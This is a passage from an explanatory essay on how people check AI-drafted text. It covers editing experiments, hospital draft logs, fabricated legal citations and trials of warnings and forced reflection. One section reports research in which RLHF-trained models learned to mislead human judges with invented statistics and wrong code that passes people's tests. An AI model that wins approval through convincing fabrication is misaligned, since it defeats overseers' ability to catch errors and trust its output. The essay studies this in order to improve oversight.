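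Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, tested source labels on 297 people with a background in computer science. Each participant edited three abstracts to prepare them for an imaginary conference. Some received the original abstracts of papers from leading conferences, and others received abstracts that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. The researchers told half of each group the source of the text. Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the published original. Participants earned $15, plus another $15 if at least two reviewers accepted an abstract chosen at random from their three.

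The table shows the average edit distance in characters and the share of edited abstracts that the reviewers accepted.

| Abstract written by | Edits, source not stated | Edits, source stated | Accepted, source not stated | Accepted, source stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 310 | 248 | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| AI | 245 | 211 | 70.6% | 77.3% |

When people were not told the source, they changed the AI abstracts by about 65 fewer characters than the human ones. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, compared with 68), and they made fewer changes to abstracts they found readable. Fluent text may have lowered their scrutiny, but clear abstracts also need less rewriting. Reviewers accepted the lightly edited AI abstracts about as often as the others, so more editing may not have been needed. The researchers did not plant errors, which could have shown whether people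 were checking fluent text less carefully.

Hazra and colleagues conclude that beliefs about authorship, rather than quality, drove much of the editing. Their evidence for this is better for human text than for AI text. People made 62 fewer changes to the same human-written abstracts when they knew that a person had written them, perhaps out of respect for the experts. They also made 34 fewer changes to AI-written abstracts when told that an AI had written them, though this difference could be due to chance. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that AI abstracts "received more extensive edits when attribution was disclosed".

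The main support for the idea that an AI label raises scrutiny comes from interviews with six of the editors. One said, "I still double check anything from AI." Another compared AI to an employee whose work is rechecked until they have proved themselves. The editors may have been less cautious than they said, as the pilots were in the engine-fire test. Acceptance rates also hint at an effect, since reviewers accepted 77.3 per cent of the AI abstracts whose editors knew the source, compared with 70.6 per cent of the others. If that difference is real, the label made people edit better without editing more, but the difference too could be due to chance.

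A label may also affect people differently. Participants who said they would use AI for such work themselves edited AI abstracts much less when the researchers disclosed the source. The label may have reassured them. In the groups that weren't told the source, people with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more heavily than the human ones, contrary to the general pattern, perhaps because they recognised the weaknesses of machine prose.

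All of these comparisons are less certain than they look. The tests of the labels treated each abstract as an independent observation, but each person edited three, and most of the variation came from individual editing habits. Accounting for this would widen the margins of error, and the effect of the label on human text was barely statistically significant even without this correction.

### A model trained to win approval

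Training a model to write drafts that people approve of can also make those drafts harder to check. Many companies train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the company trains a second model, the "reward model", to predict those ratings. The company then adjusts the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, this process may produce more of them.

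Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, 35 people judged a model's answers to questions about long stories. The model chose one of two possible answers to each question and argued for it. The judges had a copy of the story, but they could not read all of its several thousand words in the three minutes they were given. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, participants earned more for correct judgments.

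The researchers compared each model's output before and after training. They trained the story model separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing two easy tests similar to those people wrote for themselves. The figures are percentages.

| Task and reward | Judgments that were mistaken, before | After | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before | After |
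|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, easy tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models became hardly any more accurate, but people approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, people judging the trained model were wrong more than half the time on two-option questions, which is worse than chance.

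Judges caught fewer errors after the models were trained, even though they checked at least as much. People judging the stories used all of their three minutes both before and after training. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers often showed signs of being wrong, such as starting in favour of one answer and ending in favour of the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. In one case, the trained model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree.

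Training made the programs less readable, so polish can't explain the result for them. The judges struggled to follow the code and relied on their own tests, and wrong programs from the trained model often passed all of them. This experiment is not a test of polish, because the two kinds of AI output it compares differ in content as well as style, but it does show that more errors can get through even when people put in just as much effort.

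#### A dispute about the training

In a later check, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the explanation for why the models became misleading. They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 87 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. A model trained this way could not learn to answer correctly, so it could improve its score only by making its answers sound right.

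The critics retrained the story model with the general-preference reward, using a newer model and the full stories. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges or retrain the other two models. The software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from Wen's team, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

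Wen's team replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents. The critics seem right that the story results don't show what ordinary training does to a model that is given the facts. Their objection is weaker against the finding about people, who accepted more wrong answers from a model trained only to sound convincing.

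An office could recreate these conditions by accident. Suppose the benefits office sends its supplier a record of which drafts the caseworkers approved, and the supplier trains the next version on it. If Dana and her colleagues approve refusals without opening the file, their approvals are weak evidence that the refusals were right, and the supplier would be training its model to write refusals that caseworkers approve.

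### A decisive test

A decisive test would vary only the polish. For the benefits office, an experimenter could write the content of each letter as a list of statements, one of them wrong, and turn each list into a rough letter and a polished one. Both would make the same statements in the same order, at about the same length, and both would contain the words "you have 14 days to appeal". Each caseworker would see only one version of any letter, chosen at random.

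She would then need to check that the polish had not made the errors harder to recognise. She could point a separate group of people to the sentence about the deadline, give them the rule book and ask whether the sentence is right. If they judge it equally well in both versions, any difference in the main experiment must come from whether people looked or whether they reported what they saw. Atlassian's polished proposal might have failed this check, because the AI had changed its wording and length.

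The errors should include omissions as well as false statements. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which he had created by deleting information from the papers. People may have the same difficulty, since a missing fact leaves nothing on the page to question. Polish might make this worse by making a letter look complete. In Atlassian's experiment, polish reduced detection of the missing plan more than detection of the wrong measure, but this is only suggestive because there was just one flaw of each kind.

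Litvak did not count false alarms, but a test of polish would need to. Suppose, with invented figures, that caseworkers reading rough letters object to 60 per cent of the wrong statements and 30 per cent of the right ones, while those reading polished letters object to 50 and 20 per cent. The readers of polished letters miss 10 more errors per 100 wrong statements, but they also make 10 fewer needless objections per 100 right ones. By the usual statistical measure, both groups tell right from wrong about equally well. In that case, polish would have made caseworkers less inclined to object without making them worse at judging. The experimenter could learn more by recording how often caseworkers open the rule book and by asking them afterwards about anything they noticed but let pass.

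A good test would also vary the parts of polish separately, because correct spelling, neat layout and formal vocabulary might have different effects, and Atlassian changed all three at once. It would tell some people that a colleague wrote the letter and others that a machine did, to show whether polish influences people mainly because they take it as a sign of human effort.

An experiment like this would need many readers. Suppose polish lowers the share of errors that readers catch from 60 to 50 per cent. The experimenter would need about 390 independent judgments of faulty letters in each version, or 780 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Readers would have to read 1,560 letters to produce those judgments if half the letters contained an error, and 39,000 if one in 50 did, which is closer to ordinary work.

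Few researchers could pay volunteers to read that many letters, but a large office may approve as many in a few months. It could slip test letters into the normal queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and stop them before they reached a claimant. The caseworkers would be doing their ordinary job, with errors about as rare as usual. The office would learn how many wrong deadlines its staff let through.

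## Surveys and records of real use

Hospitals that use AI drafts already log what their staff do with them, and the logs don't show staff routinely accepting the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4 per cent of the replies to patients that AI drafted for them between October 2023 and August 2024.

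### Clinicians who ignore most drafts

Other hospitals report similar figures. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of drafted replies to patients. In several pilots with real messages, clinicians used between 12 and 20 per cent of the drafts. In one of these pilots, they used 17.5 per cent overall, but only 2.6 per cent with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI drafts and also found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and nearly always had to edit them. These clinicians look more careful than those in the planted-error experiment, where at least seven doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

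Hospital logs record little about how clinicians check AI drafts. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, studied 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. They counted a draft as used if the clinician clicked "start with draft" instead of starting a blank reply. Someone who clicked might then have rewritten every word or sent the draft unread. Clinicians who started a blank reply had the draft on the same screen, so they might have repeated its diagnosis in their own words and still been counted as not using it.

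The average rate of use at Stanford was 20 per cent, with every clinician weighted equally. A draft was available for about 9,600 replies, but clinicians started only about 1,400 of them, or 14.5 per cent, from the draft. Average use ranged from 11 per cent among the four primary care nurses to 44 per cent among the eight primary care pharmacists.

An unused draft wasn't necessarily rejected. The New York software drafted a reply to every message, but 80 per cent of messages got no response. Physicians tended to choose shorter drafts, and support staff tended to choose more empathetic ones. A clinician can judge length and warmth at a glance without checking whether the medical advice is right.

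Hu and colleagues describe a simulation in which about 7 per cent of AI drafts to cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. If a clinic received 1,000 drafts with that error rate and used 200, choosing them by tone and correcting nothing, about 14 dangerous replies would reach patients. If its doctors checked every draft they used, there might be none. The rate of use would be 20 per cent in both cases. People who use the most drafts may also trust them most, and in the puzzle experiments people with more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers.

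#### Time and effort

At Stanford, clinicians took an average of 260 seconds to read and answer a message in the five weeks before the pilot and 268 seconds during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They don't seem to have rushed, but most of these replies didn't start from a draft. If using a draft had cut 30 seconds from a reply, the overall average would have fallen by only about six seconds, too little for the study to detect.

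Hu and colleagues report that in a trial at another hospital, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and sent longer replies. In examples, the doctors kept the draft's pleasantries but changed its substance. These edits are better evidence of scrutiny than the extra time, since Atlassian's reviewers spent longer on the polished proposal but reported fewer of its flaws.

The Stanford clinicians said the work had become easier even though it took just as long. Their average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, although only 73 of the 162 completed both surveys and there was no comparison group. A draft could make work easier by supplying a kind opening sentence or by sparing the doctor some thought about the diagnosis, and the survey results don't show which of these happened.

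A hospital could learn much more by keeping both the draft and the message the clinician sent. Independent doctors could mark the errors in a sample of drafts that clinicians used, then count how many remained in the messages sent. If 30 of 50 errors remained, the clinicians would have let through 60 per cent.

### How much a doctor would change

Doctors also edit for reasons other than errors. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, used 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural hospital system. According to the Dartmouth news article *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the patient portal uses AI to draft replies, but according to the paper, the hospital did not use the models for live messages. To estimate how much editing AI drafts would need, the researchers compared them with replies that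 clinicians had written themselves. They trained models on about 144,000 of the exchanges and tested them on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

Their software looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. It counted content missing from the draft as text the clinician would have to add, and unmatched content in the draft as text she would have to delete. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the commercial models when the researchers told it what kinds of content a good reply might contain. Its drafts included about 43 per cent of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20 per cent of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. The researchers estimate that using it would reduce editing by about 26 per cent, compared with having no draft.

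Doctors' own replies also score low as drafts by this measure. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the estimated saving was 24 per cent. Clinicians disagree so much about what to write that they would heavily edit even a colleague's work. The near-universal editing in hospital pilots may therefore reflect personal preference as much as scrutiny.

The comparison also suggests that doctors might not notice when a model fails to ask about symptoms. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 per cent of their replies, whereas models without special instructions did so in 2 per cent. The models offered a medical assessment in 89 per cent of replies, compared with 34 per cent for clinicians. The gap may be smaller in ordinary work, because the models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers and the researchers had guided many of the clinicians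 towards asking questions.

One patient, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux, had constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor who approved the draft might find nothing false in it, because the problem is that it doesn't ask about pregnancy.

Tim Burdick, one of the researchers, told Dartmouth that a doctor who has to edit 75 per cent of a message may be better off starting again. Clinicians can open a blank reply instead. If Dana's office expects her to work from the draft, she has a stronger reason to leave a doubtful paragraph unchanged, and the low rates of draft use in hospitals may not apply to her.

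### Checking less when the work looks finished

People who ask a chatbot to make something have already decided to use it, so how they treat the result may be more revealing. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. A language model classified whether users did each of 11 things that the company considers signs of skill. Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document or a program, in 1,209 of the conversations. The table compares these with the rest.

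| What the user did | Difference when Claude made an artifact, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

People gave Claude more direction when it was making something, but they questioned the result less. Differences this large across so many conversations are unlikely to be due to chance. A general lack of engagement doesn't explain them either. Users making artifacts refined their work more than others did, and across the whole sample, people who refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't.

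Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished because it looks finished, but it did not measure how polished the work looked. Conversations with artifacts also involve different tasks from those without. Someone designing a web page has fewer facts to check than someone asking about a disease, and can test the page by opening it. The classifier uses only what users type, so it would miss Dana comparing a draft with her rule book. Anthropic acknowledges all of these limits. An experiment could remove most of them by randomly assigning people to receive the same content as plain chat or as a formatted document.

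The sample may also miss the people who defer most, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. Someone who asks for a letter, copies it and leaves does not appear in the data.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people view its product. The drop in checking is unflattering, which makes it somewhat more believable, but the company helped develop the definition of skill, its own model classified the private conversations, and outsiders can't read them. Its three recommendations are all changes to users' habits. One is to stay in the conversation longer, which also means using Claude more. The findings could equally support changing the product, such as having it mark the claims that most need checking.

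### What workers say about their own thinking

Researchers can use surveys to learn about checks that people make outside the chat. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. They reported whether they had thought critically about each task, and how confident they were in the AI's ability and their own.

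Workers were less likely to report thinking critically when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. They also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to verifying the AI's information and fitting its answers into their work.

The link with confidence in AI fits the theory that people check less when they expect fewer errors. But checking could also affect confidence, since someone who looks closely and finds mistakes will trust the AI less. The answers may also be unreliable because people don't always know how carefully they have checked, as with the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire. A worker who sees herself as careful may report both self-confidence and critical thought.

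The survey also did not test whether the finished work was right. Omar, who tested the drafts before he trusted them, would probably report high confidence in the AI and little critical thinking about today's letter, and so would someone who had never checked a draft. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells AI writing tools, although the result does not make those tools look good.

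### Scientific papers and their reviewers

Scientific papers allow a rough comparison between how writing looks and how good the work is, because other scientists review them. Kusumegi and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025) studied 2.1 million papers posted online before peer review. They found that complex prose, which usually goes with a higher chance of publication, goes with a lower chance in AI-assisted papers.

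To detect AI help, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, then looked for the rewrites' typical word choices in later abstracts. They measured complexity by the length of words and sentences, so "complex" here means harder to read. A paper counted as successful if it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. The reversal appeared in all three archives they studied and in the scores that reviewers gave 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. It also appeared when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

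The researchers conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak science. That is plausible, but their measure of quality depends on reviewers, who may mark down a sound paper because it sounds machine-written. AI-assisted papers also tended to be more complex, so complexity may partly reflect how much of the writing an author left to AI, and authors who leave more of it may also take less care over the research. The researchers say they haven't established what causes the pattern.

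Whatever the cause, an editor who judges papers by their prose has a problem, because she usually can't tell which authors used AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that papers in plain prose have a 40 per cent chance of publication whether or not AI helped. Papers in complex prose have a 50 per cent chance without AI help and 30 per cent with it. Half of the unassisted papers and four fifths of the assisted ones are in complex prose.

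| Share of papers with AI help | Chance of publication, complex papers | Chance of publication, plain papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 42% | 40% |
| 60% | 36% | 40% |

When nobody uses AI, the editor has some reason to read complex papers first. When 30 per cent of authors use it, she can learn almost nothing from the prose. At 60 per cent, favouring complex papers is slightly worse than choosing at random. In AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*, Mathijs de Vaan, one of the researchers, put the share of AI-generated writing at around 30 per cent by 2024. In biomedicine it may now be more than half, according to *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026).

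Even reviewers who aren't misled by the prose may have to read much further before they find out that a paper is weak, and they have more papers to read. Scientists who adopted AI posted between 36 and 60 per cent more papers, depending on the archive. The machine-written conference reviews suggest that some reviewers already use AI to do the reading.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may start to rely on an author's reputation or university. That would hurt some of the people AI helps most. The output of scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions rose by 43 to 89 per cent, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for scientists with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

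The reversal in the *Science* study concerns differences among AI-assisted papers, so it doesn't show that these papers are worse overall. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analysed 69,209 health informatics articles and concluded that AI help is not simply a marker of lower quality. However, these articles had already been published, so the sample excluded any weak papers that reviewers had rejected.

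### Invented cases in court

Some lawyers file citations to cases that don't exist, even though they have much stronger reasons to check a draft than people in most experiments. They sign what they file, their opponents look for mistakes, and a judge can punish them.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects court decisions about AI-hallucinated material in an online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. People without a lawyer may find it harder to look up a case, so their mistakes are weaker evidence of how carefully professionals check AI output.

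In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, lawyers used ChatGPT to help defend a client's injury claim against an airline. Charlotin records that their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers initially stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

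The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony. Evidently, professionals don't always check AI output even when the consequences are serious, but these cases can't show how often they fail to.

#### A count without a rate

Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Whether 2,334 cases is a lot depends on how many filings AI helped to write, which nobody knows. If there were a million, about one in 430 led to an entry in the database, compared with about one in 21,000 if there were 50 million. The count also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about.

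Measuring deference would require knowing how many drafts contained an invented citation before a lawyer looked at them, not just how many filings were AI-assisted. Suppose courts find invented citations in 100 filings. Lawyers might have started with 10,000 faulty drafts and caught 99 per cent of them, or with 110 and caught only 9 per cent. The court records would look the same in both cases because they don't include fake citations that lawyers deleted before filing.

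Other collections of incidents have the same weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues used language models to classify 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents. The number of reports involving overreliance grew as AI spread, and their share of all reported incidents did not decline over the decade. That share depends on what people chose to report, and few people report an error they caught in time.

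#### Fewer cases, but not necessarily more checking

The number of court cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Recent figures may still rise as he finds more cases. His database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November, more than the quarterly figures suggest for that period, so he was probably still adding older ones.

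Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers may be checking citations no more than before, or even less, since even a lawyer who never checks will file fewer invented citations if the AI produces fewer.

The errors that remain may be harder to see. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a ruling from November 2026, a Delaware court considered a brief that cited real cases but attributed invented quotations to them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer responded by removing the quotation marks and leaving the false legal claims in place. Brinsa notes that the lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had a policy on AI use and had put over 200 staff through training. He had to pay $2,500 under the court's order. Courts probably catch a smaller share of these errors than of invented cases, because anyone can find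 out that a case doesn't exist by searching for its name, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support a brief's argument.

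## Trials of ways to make people check more carefully

The Delaware lawyer whose brief misquoted real cases worked at a firm with an AI policy and a training programme. One case can't show whether such measures usually help, but researchers have tested several remedies. As with planted errors, a fair trial counts both the errors people catch and the good output they reject.

### Warnings

Warnings are easy to add, but several have failed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' warnings about a biased assistant did not reduce how much it shifted people's opinions, and Röttger and colleagues' pop-ups did not make writers edit more. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite another study in which people followed wrong recommendations even after reading that the advice could be wrong and that they could overrule it. Their own three experiments are the best evidence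 that warnings can help.

Participants played doctors looking for an imaginary disease. Each "tissue sample" was a grid of dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples as positive or negative. It mislabelled ten of them, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80 per cent were correct, or neither statement. In the second, half of 198 people recruited online read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third used the same warning with 243 people, some of whom read it but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misjudged samples with the mix that the AI got wrong.

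| Experiment | Message | Wrong with the AI on (%) | Wrong after it was off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 29 | 19 |
| First | "80% correct" | 20 | 13 |
| First | "20% wrong" | 13 | 7 |
| Second | None | 30 | 28 |
| Second | General warning | 17 | 14 |
| Third | None | 35 | 24 |
| Third | General warning | 32 | 15 |
| Third | General warning, no AI at any point | 4 | 6 |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating a system's error rate instead of its accuracy. But in the first experiment, students who read "20% wrong" did not do clearly better than those who read "80% correct". They did do clearly better than students who read neither, but only in the second half of the assisted stage.

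The general warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment, but in the third it made hardly any difference while the AI was on. The difference between these results could be due to chance. A rough pooling of the two suggests the warning reduced errors by about nine percentage points, though anything from one to 16 points would fit the data.

Vicente and Matute also conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people once the AI was off. Their reason is that unwarned people then did clearly worse than people who had never used the AI, while warned people did not. But the difference between warned and unwarned people (15 against 24 per cent) was not itself statistically significant.

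The warnings did not seem to make people reject good advice, since warned and unwarned people made about equally few mistakes on the samples that the AI labelled correctly. But people could see the right answer for themselves, and a warning may do more harm where they can't. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which people were less likely to trust a fair model after reading that it might be biased.

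#### Why some warnings might work

No experiment has directly compared the warnings that helped with those that failed, so any explanation of the difference is an inference. Specificity doesn't seem to explain it. A precise error rate and a vague message both had some effect in the tissue task, while Röttger's pop-ups failed although they described exactly how AI tends to distort opinions. Timing doesn't explain it either. The Deusto participants read their warning once, before they started, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some people beforehand. Röttger's writers saw theirs during the task, just before each decision.

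A more likely explanation is that a warning helps when people can easily act on it. Anyone who doubted a label in the tissue task could look at the cells, and people working alone got about 95 per cent of the difficult samples right. A writer who learns that her assistant favours one side has no similar way to check which arguments it left out, or whether a confidently worded paragraph overstates her view by five points.

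This fits the theory that checking is a choice. A warning makes a reader think an error is more likely, but checking is still worthwhile only if it is easy and likely to succeed. (The "early draft" label in Atlassian's experiment may have worked differently, because reviewers took it to mean that criticism was welcome.) An experimenter could test the theory by warning half of a group of caseworkers, then showing the appeal rule beside the letter to half of those warned and half of those not warned. The warning should help most when the rule is on the screen, and should help little with a letter whose reasons are slanted but true.

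### Judging first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before or while they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

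In the ordinary designs, people immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, sometimes with the AI's confidence. In the forcing designs, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. Some people had no AI help. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures for right suggestions follow from the other two columns, since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

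| | AI wrong (%) | AI right (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49 | 40 | 42 |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8 | 72 | 56 |
| Forcing designs | 27 | 67 | 57 |

When the AI was wrong, people were more than three times as likely to find the right ingredient with a forcing design as with an ordinary one, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. When the AI was right, forcing seems to have lowered scores by about five points, and because the AI was usually right, this nearly cancelled the gain. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 19 times in 20, people would score about four points lower with forcing than without it. The five-point loss is a rough estimate, but a loss like this is why a remedy that catches many more errors may not improve the work overall.

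The benefit was also smaller for the whole task. When the AI was wrong, people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 9 per cent of the time with forcing and 3 per cent without it.

The three forcing designs did not differ clearly from one another. That matters to an office because a click takes almost no time, whereas a 30-second wait on each of 10,000 letters adds up to 83 hours. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

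#### Who benefits, and who objects

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, though those differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worse with designs they liked and trusted more. A company that chose a design by asking its users would therefore risk picking one that led people to miss more of the AI's errors.

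Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the more thoughtful half's success rate on the whole task from 2 to 11 per cent. The other half's rate rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. The researchers worry that forcing mostly helps people who already do well. But both halves improved by similar amounts on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, so the evidence for unequal benefit is mixed. Only the more thoughtful half clearly trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

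#### Practice without the machine

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) used an earlier version of the tissue task to test whether people who learn a task before using AI are harder to mislead. About half of the 197 participants classified 40 samples with the AI and then 40 without it, and the rest did the reverse.

Starting without the AI did not protect people, although the researchers had expected it to. While working alone, these participants misjudged 7 per cent of the samples with the critical mix. Once they had the AI and it began labelling those samples wrongly, they misjudged 37 per cent, the same as people who had used it from the start. About 81 per cent of all participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

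This is consistent with the result on cognitive forcing. People who started alone had practised on other samples, but they still saw the AI's label at the same moment as each new sample. Deciding about the case at hand before seeing the AI's answer may protect people in a way that general practice does not. Dana's experience of writing letters by hand may therefore help her less than working out each deadline before she opens the draft, though practice on 40 samples is not equivalent to years in a job.

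#### Repeating the machine's errors

People who had started with the AI kept making its mistakes after it was gone, and got 33 per cent of the critical samples wrong. In a separate experiment with 199 people, errors fell from 35 to 18 per cent when the AI was switched off, but people who had never used it were wrong only 5 per cent of the time.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned the AI's faulty rule, or may have needed time to get back into the habit of looking. Five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where looking harder could not reveal a majority, give the first explanation some support. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of these in the direction of its earlier errors, compared with 2.2 for those who had not. The unaided samples came straight after the assisted ones, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

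If the effect lasts, it is a problem for an office's own audits. Checking a random sample of letters guards against a systematic mistake only if the auditors don't share it. Staff who have approved hundreds of letters saying "14 days" may believe that 14 is right. It would be safer to have the sample checked by someone who hasn't worked with the drafts, or to require auditors to compare the letters with the rule book.

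### Records and displays

Shaw and Nave found that paying people for accuracy while giving them immediate feedback made them reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers. A workplace can also hold people accountable by keeping records, but a record of what the machine recommended may discourage them from overruling it.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session used no AI. In the other three, the researchers supplied invented AI results, 12 of which were wrong, and told the radiologists whether the patient's file would keep the AI's result. In the final session, the file kept the result, and a box on the image marked anything the AI called abnormal.

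The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had suspected the purpose of the study. The table shows how often the other five made the wrong decision when the AI was wrong.

| | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" (%) | Needless follow-up scans when the AI said "abnormal" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7 | 51.4 |
| Result kept | 33.0 | 86.0 |
| Result not kept | 26.7 | 80.5 |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7 | 80.5 |

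Radiologists ordered more needless scans when they believed the AI's result would stay on file. They also missed more cancers, though that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when anyone can later look up what it recommended. With the box, radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. They also found more cancers when the AI was right, so they were not rejecting more of its good advice.

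These results are fragile. The AI wrongly cleared only four patients, so each figure for missed cancers is based on 20 decisions, and the apparent benefit of the box is a difference of only two or three decisions. The box also came last for everyone, after they had read the same images three times.

The reason the box helped is not obvious either, since the images where radiologists missed fewer cancers were the ones the AI called normal, and it drew no boxes on those. The researchers think the boxes on other images may have saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the rest. Practice could have had the same effect.

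If the finding about records holds up, an office faces a dilemma. Comparing each draft with the letter that went out is the best way to learn whether caseworkers are correcting errors, but Dana may hesitate to change a draft if she thinks a manager will ask why she overruled the system. The office could keep the drafts to study error rates and leave them out of the claimant's file and Dana's appraisal. Nobody has tested whether that would reassure caseworkers.

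### Help with finding flaws

Another approach is to have a second AI point out mistakes to the person checking. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found many more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's criticisms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues extended the idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise ChatGPT's programs.

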